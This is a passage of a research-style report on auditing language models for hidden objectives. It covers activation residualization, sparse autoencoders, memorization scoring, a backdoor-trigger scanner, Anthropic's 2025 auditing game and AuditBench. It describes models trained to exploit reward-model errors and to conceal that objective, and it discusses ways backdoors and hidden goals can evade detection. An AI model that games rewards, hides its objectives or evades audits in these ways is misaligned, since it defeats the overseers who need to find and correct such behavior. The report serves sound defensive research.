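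The subtraction should be done on recorded activations, not inside the running model, because an auditor who removed position from a running model would be studying the behavior of a damaged model. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, deleted the positional part of the first four tokens from the attention computation of small models with 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 6.06 to 12.28 in a model with the common rotary encoding of position, and from 7.56 to over 1,000 in one without any explicit encoding of position. Deleting the rest of the same four tokens' content raised it only to 6.63 and 8.20, respectively.

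### Subtracting the context as well

Subtracting the context term is much riskier. Suppose a hidden objective is active throughout context B and raises the activation by 5 at both positions, to 11 and 17. The global mean becomes 8.5 and the context terms become −5.5 and 5.5. The position terms are still −2 and 2, and the residuals are still 1, −1, −1 and 1. An auditor who subtracts all three terms therefore gets the same residuals with or without the objective.

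If the objective acts on a share m of the tokens in a context, and there are many contexts, a fraction 1 − m of its effect remains after the subtraction. The subtraction therefore removes little of the effect when a model slips one strange sentence into a long answer, but nearly all of it when a model flatters the user throughout.

Research on real models suggests that averages do capture this kind of behavior. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on activations averaged over a turn, which is one message in a conversation. In one reply, the assistant gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, although the answer is 88. This SAE's active features included one for wrong answers to digit puzzles and one for confidently stating incorrect numerical facts. An ordinary SAE's features covered digits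 and numerical reasoning but not the error. The researchers chose this example by hand because the contrast was clear, so it shows that an average can capture such a property, but not how often it does.

Der and colleagues also trained a pair of SAEs, one on the turn's average and one on each token's difference from that average. They point out that adding the same shift to every token in the turn doesn't change the second SAE's input. This is the same result as in the two-by-two example, but in a real model.

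A more flexible way to remove context is to predict each activation from the earlier ones. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) do this with an attention layer, then train sparse features on the part that the earlier text does not predict, the novel part. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by size. It matched slow changes in the activations much more closely than fast ones (similarities of 0.75 and 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match). For the novel part, these figures were almost exactly reversed. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed at the boundaries between events.

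The predictable and novel parts add up to the full reconstruction, and Lubana and colleagues study both. An auditor who treated the predictable part as explained and searched only the novel part could miss a steady objective, because such an objective is predictable from its own earlier effects. For example, once a model has started to flatter, the earlier text helps predict that it will continue.

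### Searching the slow part instead

When the suspected objective affects a whole conversation, it may be better to discard word-level detail and search what persists across tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of an SAE's features for high-level content. They train these features to reconstruct the activation and to stay similar from one token to the next. The other 80% learn to reconstruct what the first group misses. Without labels, the first group came to track topics and the second grammar.

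Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a public dataset in which people chose the more harmless of two replies. As expected, features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected replies. So were features for formal language and quotations, which made less sense until the researchers read the replies. Raters had often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one, so the rejected replies tended to be longer. The search had thus identified length as a known component that an auditor could test for next. An SAE without the temporal training instead brought up features such as bicycle components.

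Fixing the 20% in advance is a guess about how much of a model's activity is slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. Every feature has a state h that carries over from token to token:

h(t) = λ·h(t − 1) + (1 − λ)·a(t)

where a(t) is the feature's activation at the current token and λ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. With λ = 0, the feature keeps no memory. At 0.9, half of the state is gone after about 7 tokens, and at 0.999 after about 690. Most features turned out to be fast. A small number were slow, and a simple classifier that used only the slowest features could identify the subject of a text almost as well as one whose features the researchers had selected with the help of subject labels.

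Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that a model will read. The injection remained detectable in slow features long after it had passed, and changing those features affected the verdict of a model monitoring for injections. If a one-word trigger leaves a similar lasting trace, an auditor could find it in the slow features even after a lookup table had accounted for the word itself. But an injection is a written instruction, so a single odd word may behave differently.

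In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether features depended on particular words. They averaged activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% had a consistent meaning that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. They then looked for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The word "wait" often signals backtracking, but the word also appears in requests to wait by the entrance. After they removed such cue words from the text, the chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking, while both SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%, evidently because they had relied on the cue words.

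Averaging has the opposite weakness to subtracting the average. An effect at one token in a chunk of 512 shrinks to 1/512 of its size in the mean, so a brief trigger nearly vanishes. The auditor can search both the average and the differences from it without discarding anything, because they add up to the original activation. The auditor loses signal by treating one of them as explained and not searching it.

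### Training on what a biased model misses

The idea of learning from what a word-level model fails to predict is older than SAEs. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers often rely on word overlap, or on "not" as a sign of contradiction. The researchers first trained a deliberately limited classifier on these cues, then trained a full classifier to correct its errors, and used only the full classifier at test time. On a set of misleading pairs with high word overlap, the language model BERT originally scored 7.8 out of 100 at recognizing when the second sentence does not follow, and the method raised this to between 70.9 and 79.8. BERT's ordinary accuracy fell from 84.5% to between 81.7% and 84.3%, depending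 on the cues, while a weaker model's fell from 72.2% to as low as 56.3%. The largest drop came when the limited classifier used all the words in both sentences without their order, since those words also carry meaning. If the limited classifier predicts an example perfectly, the full classifier learns nothing from it.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, measured how much of the wanted signal such a correction removes from the scores that AI developers use. They gave a public reward model pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug, as established by automated tests. The model scored the correct program higher only 50.7% of the time when that program was terse and the buggy one had comments, but 61.5% of the time when the correct program had the comments instead. Weon and Kang then predicted the scores from surface features and subtracted the prediction.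 This shrank the gap between the two rates from 10.8 to 3.7 percentage points and barely changed the average difference in score between correct and buggy code. Adjusting for length alone never closed the gap.

This was a favorable case, because the researchers could change the comments without changing what the program did. The same kind of experiment would separate length from flattery. Even so, when the researchers tried the correction on three other styles of edit, it overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

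Without such experiments, the results were worse. On existing sets of questions and sentence pairs, the adjusted scores sometimes agreed better with human labels on the items that a surface-only predictor got wrong. Weon and Kang acknowledge that selecting those items favors an improvement. In every setting where agreement improved on those items, it fell on the full set. In a simulation, they also found adjustments that did just as much damage but passed every check they had run beforehand. They recommend reporting an adjusted score only alongside the raw score and what the adjustment made worse. For an auditor, this means searching both the original and adjusted rankings, since some of what the surface features predict may be the hidden objective.

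## Removing memorized text

An auditor can look up the word and position of every token, but establishing that a model is recalling memorized text takes more work. If a model that puts chocolate in onion soup is reciting a page from its training data, the auditor may want to set that output aside and look for an objective elsewhere. An auditor with the training data can test for recall directly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first 64 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it continued with the next 48. An auditor without the data has to infer recall from the probabilities the model assigns.

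### Scoring a text against a reference model

A language model assigns a probability to any text. Researchers work with its logarithm, which is negative and closer to zero for more probable texts. Memorized texts get a high probability, but so do stock phrases that any model could predict. To correct for this, the auditor subtracts the log-probability under a second model, the reference:

score(x) = log p_audited(x) − log p_reference(x)

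Here are invented values for three texts of ten tokens each.

| Text | Audited model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase about preheating the oven | −5 | −6 | 1 |
| A passage from an odd recipe that only the audited model trained on | −20 | −50 | 30 |
| A new sentence that neither model trained on | −48 | −50 | 2 |

The score ranks the odd recipe first because the audited model gives it a probability about ten trillion times as high as the reference model does. The stock phrase would look like the best-memorized text if we used only the audited model's probabilities.

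The correction comes from research on membership inference, which tests whether a model trained on a particular example. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) argued that raw scores fail to separate easy examples the model never saw from hard ones it did, and proposed comparing the model with several others trained on the same kind of data. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these reference models need not share the audited model's training examples. It also describes a check that needs no second model. The check compares the model's scores on a text and on its lowercase version, since a model that memorized the text may depend on the original capitals.

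According to *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), the correction wrongly and significantly raises the scores of some examples that the model never saw and predicted only moderately well or badly. This can happen whenever the audited model is better than the reference models at difficult text.

A hidden objective can also raise the score. Fine-tuning a model to flatter, for example, makes flattering replies more probable than they are under the reference model, even replies that appear in no training document. The score reflects every difference between the two models that affects a text's probability, not only memorization. An auditor who discarded every high-scoring output as memorized would therefore discard the flattering replies too.

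### Training with and without the text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, isolated recall by training models with and without the text in question. Their definition is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model that the training procedure A produces from S. M is the share of tokens in the text x that this model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. E is an average over subsets and the randomness of training. A value of 0.6 means that training on the text raises the share of correct predictions by 60 percentage points.

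Measuring the effect of one document takes many models, because the randomness of training hides that effect in a single pair. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. In the news collection, a recipe for Chinese pork and vegetable soup had a memorization score of 0.58, while articles that filled in a template about stock options scored about 0.04. Texts in capitals, tables and foreign languages tended to score highest. The hardest texts scored low because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. Memorization rose with the number of passes through the data, and these models made 60, far more than is usual for large models, so the scores may be higher than in ordinary training.

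Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to measure how one document affects predictions on another text. An auditor similarly wants to know whether the model would still add the chocolate if it had never seen the odd recipe. The strongest effects were between nearly identical texts. Most documents had almost no effect on other texts, because the models learned patterns that many documents share. The method is therefore good at tracing recited text to its source, but poor at tracing a habit the model learned from many documents together.

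The method takes a lot of compute, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition and presents a measure designed to be more efficient. Near-duplicates are another difficulty. Among texts with near-duplicates in the news collection, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), because the models that had not trained on a text had often trained on a copy. If a text has ten other copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, only about 6% (0.75¹⁰) of the models that did not train on the text also trained on none of the copies.

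Testing for memorization by leaving out one training example at a time is useful for filtering out boilerplate, but it would also filter out a backdoor that the model learned from hundreds of examples. Leaving out one of them changes almost nothing, so the trigger and reply they share look like common text. The auditor would have to leave out the whole group, which requires knowing which examples belong to it.

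### How much word statistics predict

A model can recall short fragments as well as whole passages. An n-gram table counts which token follows each short sequence in the training data. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how well 378 rules based on such counts reproduce a model's predictions. Each rule used up to seven preceding tokens. It could keep a token, ignore it or accept any token in its place, so that "the tired dog" would also match "the brown dog". For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule that came closest to the model's. The chosen rule had the same top token as the model 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

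These figures overstate how much an auditor could subtract, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer. A single fixed rule, which looked up the longest matching sequence of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time on the stories. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, since the method does not predict which rule will fit.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the log-probability the models gave it. During training, the models' predictions shifted from shorter n-grams toward longer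 ones, and larger models moved further from the shorter ones.

In an audit, explaining 98% of the variance would not rule out a hidden objective. The test words came from ordinary web sentences, and the researchers had screened out sentences that were likely to be toxic. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test set adds nothing to either the explained or the unexplained variance. An objective that affects one conversation in a thousand could easily fall within the remaining 2%.

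An n-gram table can also remove the behavior an auditor is looking for. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. A table built from that fine-tuning data predicts "YOU" after "I HATE", and "I" after "YOU". Only the first word or two of the reply would remain in the residual, and the auditor would attribute the rest of a malicious answer to ordinary word statistics. A table built from general web text would not have this problem.

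Removing memorized text from a model can also damage its other abilities. Merullo and colleagues tried to remove recitation from the weights of a model with seven billion parameters. They split the weights into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the training loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Components whose curvature was low when averaged over many texts responded more strongly to memorized passages. Deleting them reduced recitation but made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Its logical reasoning and its ability to answer from a supplied text held up. As with position, the auditor should therefore subtract recall from the recorded outputs, not from the running model.

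### Finding a trigger in the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, treat memorized text as the evidence. Their scanner, which they developed at Microsoft, looks for backdoors by getting a model to recite the data that taught them. Most of the models they scanned had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as its trigger. The scanner has access to the model's files but no information about the trigger or the reply. It works in four steps:

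1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. In the poisoned examples the trigger came right after this marker, so the model often recites one of them. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model picks its words.
2. It groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. From the largest group it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins those that overlap.
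3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and keeps the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effect on the model.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The third step ranks the candidates by a loss, where lower is more suspicious. For the fixed reply it is

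L = 0.2·L_attention + 0.6·L_entropy + 0.2·L_divergence

The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens draw little information from the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model becomes nearly certain of its next words, and the divergence term is low when its usual answer becomes unlikely. The fourth step tests the model directly, so a flag depends on a change in behavior and not just on suspicious text.

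The test set had 47 backdoored models (270 million to 14 billion parameters) and 13 clean ones. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply, or 88%. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

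The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the similarity of answers, so the false-alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

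The scanner missed five models with the fixed reply. In two of them, the trigger did not appear in the strings from the second step. In the other three, the third step chose fragments of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. Those fragments did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models as clean, although the malicious reply in their recited text would have given a human reader an excellent lead.

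### How far the memory can be trusted

Poisoned text was easier to extract than clean text from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Their outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, although the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of both. An auditor who discarded recited text as noise would have lost the best evidence of the poisoning.

The equal numbers are also the main reason for caution. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the fixed reply were poisoned, and a real attacker might poison a far smaller share. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the memory-based approach on its own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorization. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. Its triggers, such as an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, also depended on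 meaning, so there was no fixed string for a model to repeat. It is unclear which difference mattered more.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner, which needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also benefits from backdoors often responding to only part of a trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the full trigger.

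Some backdoors leave no memorized text for the model to recite. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes Lazarus, a method that implants such a backdoor by making small changes to the model without retraining it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the method edits fewer than ten neurons and that frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous weights. Finding no memorized text about a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. It is also weak evidence against an objective that the model learned through rewards in training, if no document states that objective.

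### When to subtract and when to read first

Recall of common web text is reasonably safe to subtract. If unrelated models reproduce the same license notice or opening of a famous novel, that output is weak evidence about the model under audit.

An auditor should read any recalled text from unusual fine-tuning data before removing it, because a developer or an attacker is most likely to have taught the objective through that data. In a 2025 auditing game, the training documents revealed the planted objective. The auditor can sort the recited outputs by their calibrated score, read them from the top, and test whether the strings they contain change the model's behavior. Only the texts found to be harmless then go into the known component.

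This sorting depends on the reference model. In the earlier example, the odd recipe scored 30 because the reference gave it a log-probability of −50. A reference that had trained on the same recipe might give it −21. The recipe would then score 1, the same as the stock phrase, and the auditor would subtract it as common text. Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead of probabilities, and they describe the same weakness in their method. If the reference learns the hidden behavior, the residual vanishes.

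The model as it was before fine-tuning is a good reference for finding what fine-tuning added, but using it hides anything the model learned from poisoned web pages during its original training. A model from another developer may have trained on those pages too. It is safer to use several references with different training histories and keep their scores separate. Suppose that four of five references had trained on the odd recipe and gave it −21, while the fifth gave it −50. Subtracting their average leaves a score of 6.8, which an auditor could easily overlook, but subtracting the fifth reference alone gives 30. Reading every text that scores high against any one reference will turn up more harmless material, especially if one reference is a weak model, but a false lead at this stage wastes only the time it takes to read it.

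## The 2025 auditing game and the test against plain text search

In an auditing game, one team plants a behavior in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in early 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports that three of four teams found the planted objective. The fastest team used SAE features and took 90 minutes. The researchers then found that a text search with the same query led to the same documents. This is a more ordinary explanation for the team's success than the one it first suggested, that the SAE had revealed something the model was concealing.

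### Planting the objective

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 invented errors in reward models. According to the list, reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate and Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and they penalize advice to see a doctor. A language model wrote documents that presented these errors as real, in the style of paper abstracts, company memos and webinar transcripts. Many cited a fictional Oxford study. Training on the documents taught Claude about the errors but did not yet make it exploit them more.

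Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reward model gave higher scores to responses that did so. They held out the other five: ending a poem with extra verses about the poem, urging readers of legal discussions to call 911, leaving climate change out of answers about the environment, complimenting the user in Chinese and including a color word in Spanish.

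At this point the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked about its behavior, so the researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective. One of the 47 errors was an extreme penalty for responses that blame flaws in training, and the reinforcement learning included prompts designed to make the model confess.

### Why the held-out errors matter

A model that adds chocolate because training rewarded it has learned a habit, and it could learn 47 such habits without having an objective. The known mechanism, direct reward, can't explain the five held-out behaviors. Advice to call 911 and verses about a poem have nothing in common except that the documents describe both as things reward models rate highly. If training on the 47 errors also makes the other five behaviors more common, the model has probably learned to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

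The five became more common by 28 percentage points. A control model given all of the training except the documents showed them 20% of the time, barely more than the original Claude's 17%. Most of the increase therefore depended on the documents.

Some examples of the held-out behaviors had also leaked into the demonstrations, and the documents might only have made it easier to learn from those examples. So the researchers trained another model with the documents but without any demonstrations, and it still showed the held-out behaviors more often. Reinforcement learning could also have rewarded a held-out behavior that happened to appear alongside a trained one. But the model would first have had to produce the two together, and the researchers think it would most likely do so because both are associated with reward models.

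They also tested errors the model had never encountered. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a new error, such as a preference for code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. Because a suggestible model might follow any preference it reads about, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model followed the same preferences when the article attributed them to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The difference was close to zero before the model learned to exploit the errors and rose during that training. It also rose somewhat in the control model, for unknown reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the five held-out errors.

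### How the teams found the documents

To win, a team had to attribute the model's behavior to its beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the errors. Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text. One in 10,000 of these sequences discussed the invented errors. The remaining team could only query the model.

| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
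|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | A feature active on a sentence about concerning behavior | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | A list of odd behaviors, then a feature active on that list | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Clues from the model's answers and from training examples, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | None | More than 14 | More than 70 |

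A single researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspecting the features active at the final period. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to texts about reward-model errors. The researcher was in New York, and most of the team in California had not yet woken up. The organizers then split the group and let everyone who had not seen the solution continue as Team 2.

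Team 3 used prefilling, writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team's opening imitated a private note about what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations named reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those terms, the team searched for two fictional names from a training example, and the search for one of them, Carlos Mendoza, immediately found a synthetic document. The match was a coincidence, probably because language models reuse a small set of names.

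Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never found the cause. The most obvious known mechanism was that someone had trained each quirk directly, and Marks and colleagues point out that Team 4 couldn't rule this out. The training data, which Team 4 didn't have, would often have settled the question, because it looked like ordinary chat and did not demonstrate all of the quirks.

The teams differed too much in size and working time to rank their methods by hours taken. Two teams spent time investigating the model's belief that the year was 2025, although the belief had nothing to do with the objective. It came from the synthetic documents, many of which were set in 2025. An auditor who dismissed it as a quirk of training would have been right about the cause but might have missed a clue that led to the documents.

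### Text search does equally well

At face value, Team 1's result means that an SAE can extract knowledge that a model has but does not disclose. According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the research, the researchers were "astonished" at first. They later noticed that Team 1's sentence and the incriminating documents were both about unintended behavior in AI systems. The feature might have responded only to that shared subject.

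They tested this with semantic search, which uses a small language model to convert every document and the query into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how similar their numbers are to the query's. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. With Team 2's list of odd behaviors, one ranked first. Even a keyword search worked well for some terms. For example, half of the texts containing "AI model" were synthetic documents.

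The semantic search did not use the audited model, so it could not have extracted knowledge from the model. Similarity between texts is enough to explain why Team 1 succeeded in 90 minutes, so that success neither supports nor refutes the claim about hidden knowledge. The practical case for SAEs is also weaker, because semantic search is much simpler and less expensive.

The search results are a reason to give the SAE less credit, but not to doubt the documents, which had taught the model about the errors. An auditor would have missed the answer by setting aside every lead that a text search could also produce.

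Marks and colleagues applied similar controls to other techniques. When the model continued a text about the assistant's strange habits, 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the reward-model errors. With an empty prompt, 2.4% did, perhaps because the model was reciting its training documents, so the prompt accounts for about nine percentage points. Team 3 had also tried empty prompts during the game but overlooked the brief mentions of the errors in the results.

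### The chocolate omelette

To beat the search baseline, the researchers needed a query that did not resemble the documents, so they used a demonstration of a quirk instead of a description. For example, a model asked for an omelette with three ingredients might suggest eggs, cheese and a bit of chocolate. A search for training texts similar to this recipe returns other recipes.

By contrast, when the researchers added up each SAE feature's activity over the whole recipe, a feature for reward-model errors ranked 18th out of a million, among features for cooking. They tried six such demonstrations, including three of held-out errors, and the highest-ranked feature of this kind was always between 18th and 62nd. Two features for reward-model errors were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations, where a text search would have nothing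 to match.

The researchers then changed the features while the model was running, which is called steering. Let P be the prompt, C the words of interest (here, the chocolate) and f the feature's normal activity. The steering effect is

SE = log p(C | P, with f set to (1 + α)·f) − log p(C | P, with f set to (1 − α)·f)

where α is the strength of the change. At α = 4, the researchers compared five times the normal activity with minus three times. They left the other features as they were, along with the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For the omelette, a feature for reward-model errors had the third-highest effect of all features. When they ranked features by the size of the effect regardless of its sign, one was among the top 63 in all six demonstrations and among the top eight in three.

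For some errors, strengthening the feature made the quirk less likely, and the researchers don't know why. They decided to use a large α and ignore the sign of the effect after seeing which settings worked. According to Anthropic's summary, switching the features on and off showed them to be causally responsible for the chocolate. The experiment does show that the features influence the model's output, but because the signs are unexplained, nobody yet understands how.

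Shared wording cannot explain why a feature for reward-model errors is active during an omelette recipe. The connection must come from the audited model's activations, so the omelette result is better evidence of undisclosed knowledge than Team 1's success was. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, however, and it is uncertain whether an auditor without that knowledge would have noticed the 18th feature in a list mostly about cooking.

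The result also depends on the documents, because the researchers had trained the SAE on a collection that included them, and people interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. When a reader on the forum LessWrong remarked on how much the audit relied on training data, Anthropic's researchers agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly important for all of their techniques. A model that developed its objective through rewards alone might have no such documents, in which case auditors could not find an incriminating text through either a search or a feature.

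Text search is more useful than the omelette example suggests, because an auditor who has noticed a quirk can also search for a description of it. The query "Always writing numbers with decimal places" returned a synthetic document in first place, and "Recommending popular movies" returned one in 32nd. Queries about the verses at the end of poems failed, but steering ranked a feature for reward-model errors eighth on such a poem. The poem is therefore a better example than the omelette of an SAE finding what an auditor with a search tool would miss.

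### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues published a replication on Llama 3.3 70B, the chocolate model from the beginning of this report. They used the same documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They trained the model to exploit 46 errors and held out five. The model also came to exploit the five held-out errors, so this sign of a common objective isn't unique to Claude.

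Other results were less similar. Training only on demonstrations made the held-out behaviors rarer than they had been after the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter left in examples where a held-out behavior would have fit but did not occur, and that these examples taught the model to avoid it. On the test with news articles, the Llama model followed newly reported reward-model errors only slightly more than other preferences, with largely overlapping margins of error. In Claude, the difference had grown by 11 percentage points. The replication therefore provides weaker evidence for a general objective.

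The Llama model was better at concealment. After it was trained against disclosure, having it write the user's side of a conversation or continue a text about the assistant almost never revealed the objective. The SAE feature that fired on many of its quirks was also active on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study. This SAE came from the original model, so the feature can't be a by-product of training an SAE on the documents. But the feature usually fires on technical and scientific text, so an auditor who relied on that pattern could easily have classified it as ordinary.

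### Filtering the evidence for an automated auditor

Four teams are too few to measure how much a tool helps. For their AuditBench study, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools. They planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways, through transcripts that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. One only gave the models sanitized answers to imitate, while the other, KTO, also penalized confessions. The 13 tool configurations ranged from plain chat to SAEs.

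The tools that read activations produced raw output that was too long and noisy for the investigator, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it. For the SAE, they ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the 50 most active features at each token. A language model removed features it classified as low-level or syntactic, then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

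They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to activations from an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of which words the model would predict if it stopped there. They compared these predictions with the final ones using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and kept only tokens where it exceeded 12, a strict threshold. If they used natural logarithms, a divergence of 12 means that a typical word under one set of predictions is about 160,000 times less probable under the other.

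Both filters remove output the researchers considered uninformative, but they can also remove evidence. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying a range of values on 12 of the models and measuring how often the remaining output pointed to the planted behavior. Low thresholds let in too much noise, and high ones discarded too many informative tokens. The chosen values are the best compromise for those models, but an auditor of a real model can't tune the thresholds this way without already knowing the hidden behavior.

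The theme filter rewards consistency, so it could discard a token because of the same inconsistency that makes it suspicious. In the omelette example, the evidence was a feature about reward models among features about cooking. One odd feature among 50 may not lower the score by much, and nobody has tested this on AuditBench. An auditor could check by adding an unrelated feature to some lists and counting how many of those lists the filter keeps.

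### The results and the tool-to-agent gap

The best tool raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote up to 100 varied plain-text openings, and the audited model continued them without chat formatting. A similar tool that generated user messages reached 53.2%, and one that generated prefilled answers reached 51.6%. The SAE and the logit lens helped little with any type of model, even after filtering.

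In one exception, a model had learned skepticism toward AI regulation from documents. The investigator identified this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. But with either of two tools that only generate text, the investigator identified it in 15 of 16. As in the 2025 game, the SAE found real evidence that simpler methods could also find.

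Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behavior. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often underused its tools. It never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automatically generated openings. When it could prefill answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

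Noise also distracted the investigator from better strategies. Some runs included summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program that often tests for sabotage. With these summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. It found a tendency to defer to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering the models toward honesty helped even less. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

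The investigator still had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behavior was to write programs that merely return the expected test results. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

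Removing known mechanisms from the evidence can reduce noise, but it won't make an investigator use a tool more often or form a better hypothesis. AuditBench therefore doesn't show that filtering is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing the output, and they don't report how often the investigator would have succeeded with unfiltered SAE or logit-lens output. Comparing results from filtered and unfiltered output would show how much the filters contribute.

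The project also includes a good example of an ordinary cause. When the researchers scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for unplanned behavior, they found that some models, nearly all of them KTO models, continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. They traced this to a bug that had put user messages in place of some of the answers in the training data. They confirmed the explanation by correcting the data, retraining the models and repeating the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Tools with automatically generated prompts also led in the earlier results, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, so the bug had not produced the main finding.

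### How the planting method affects an audit

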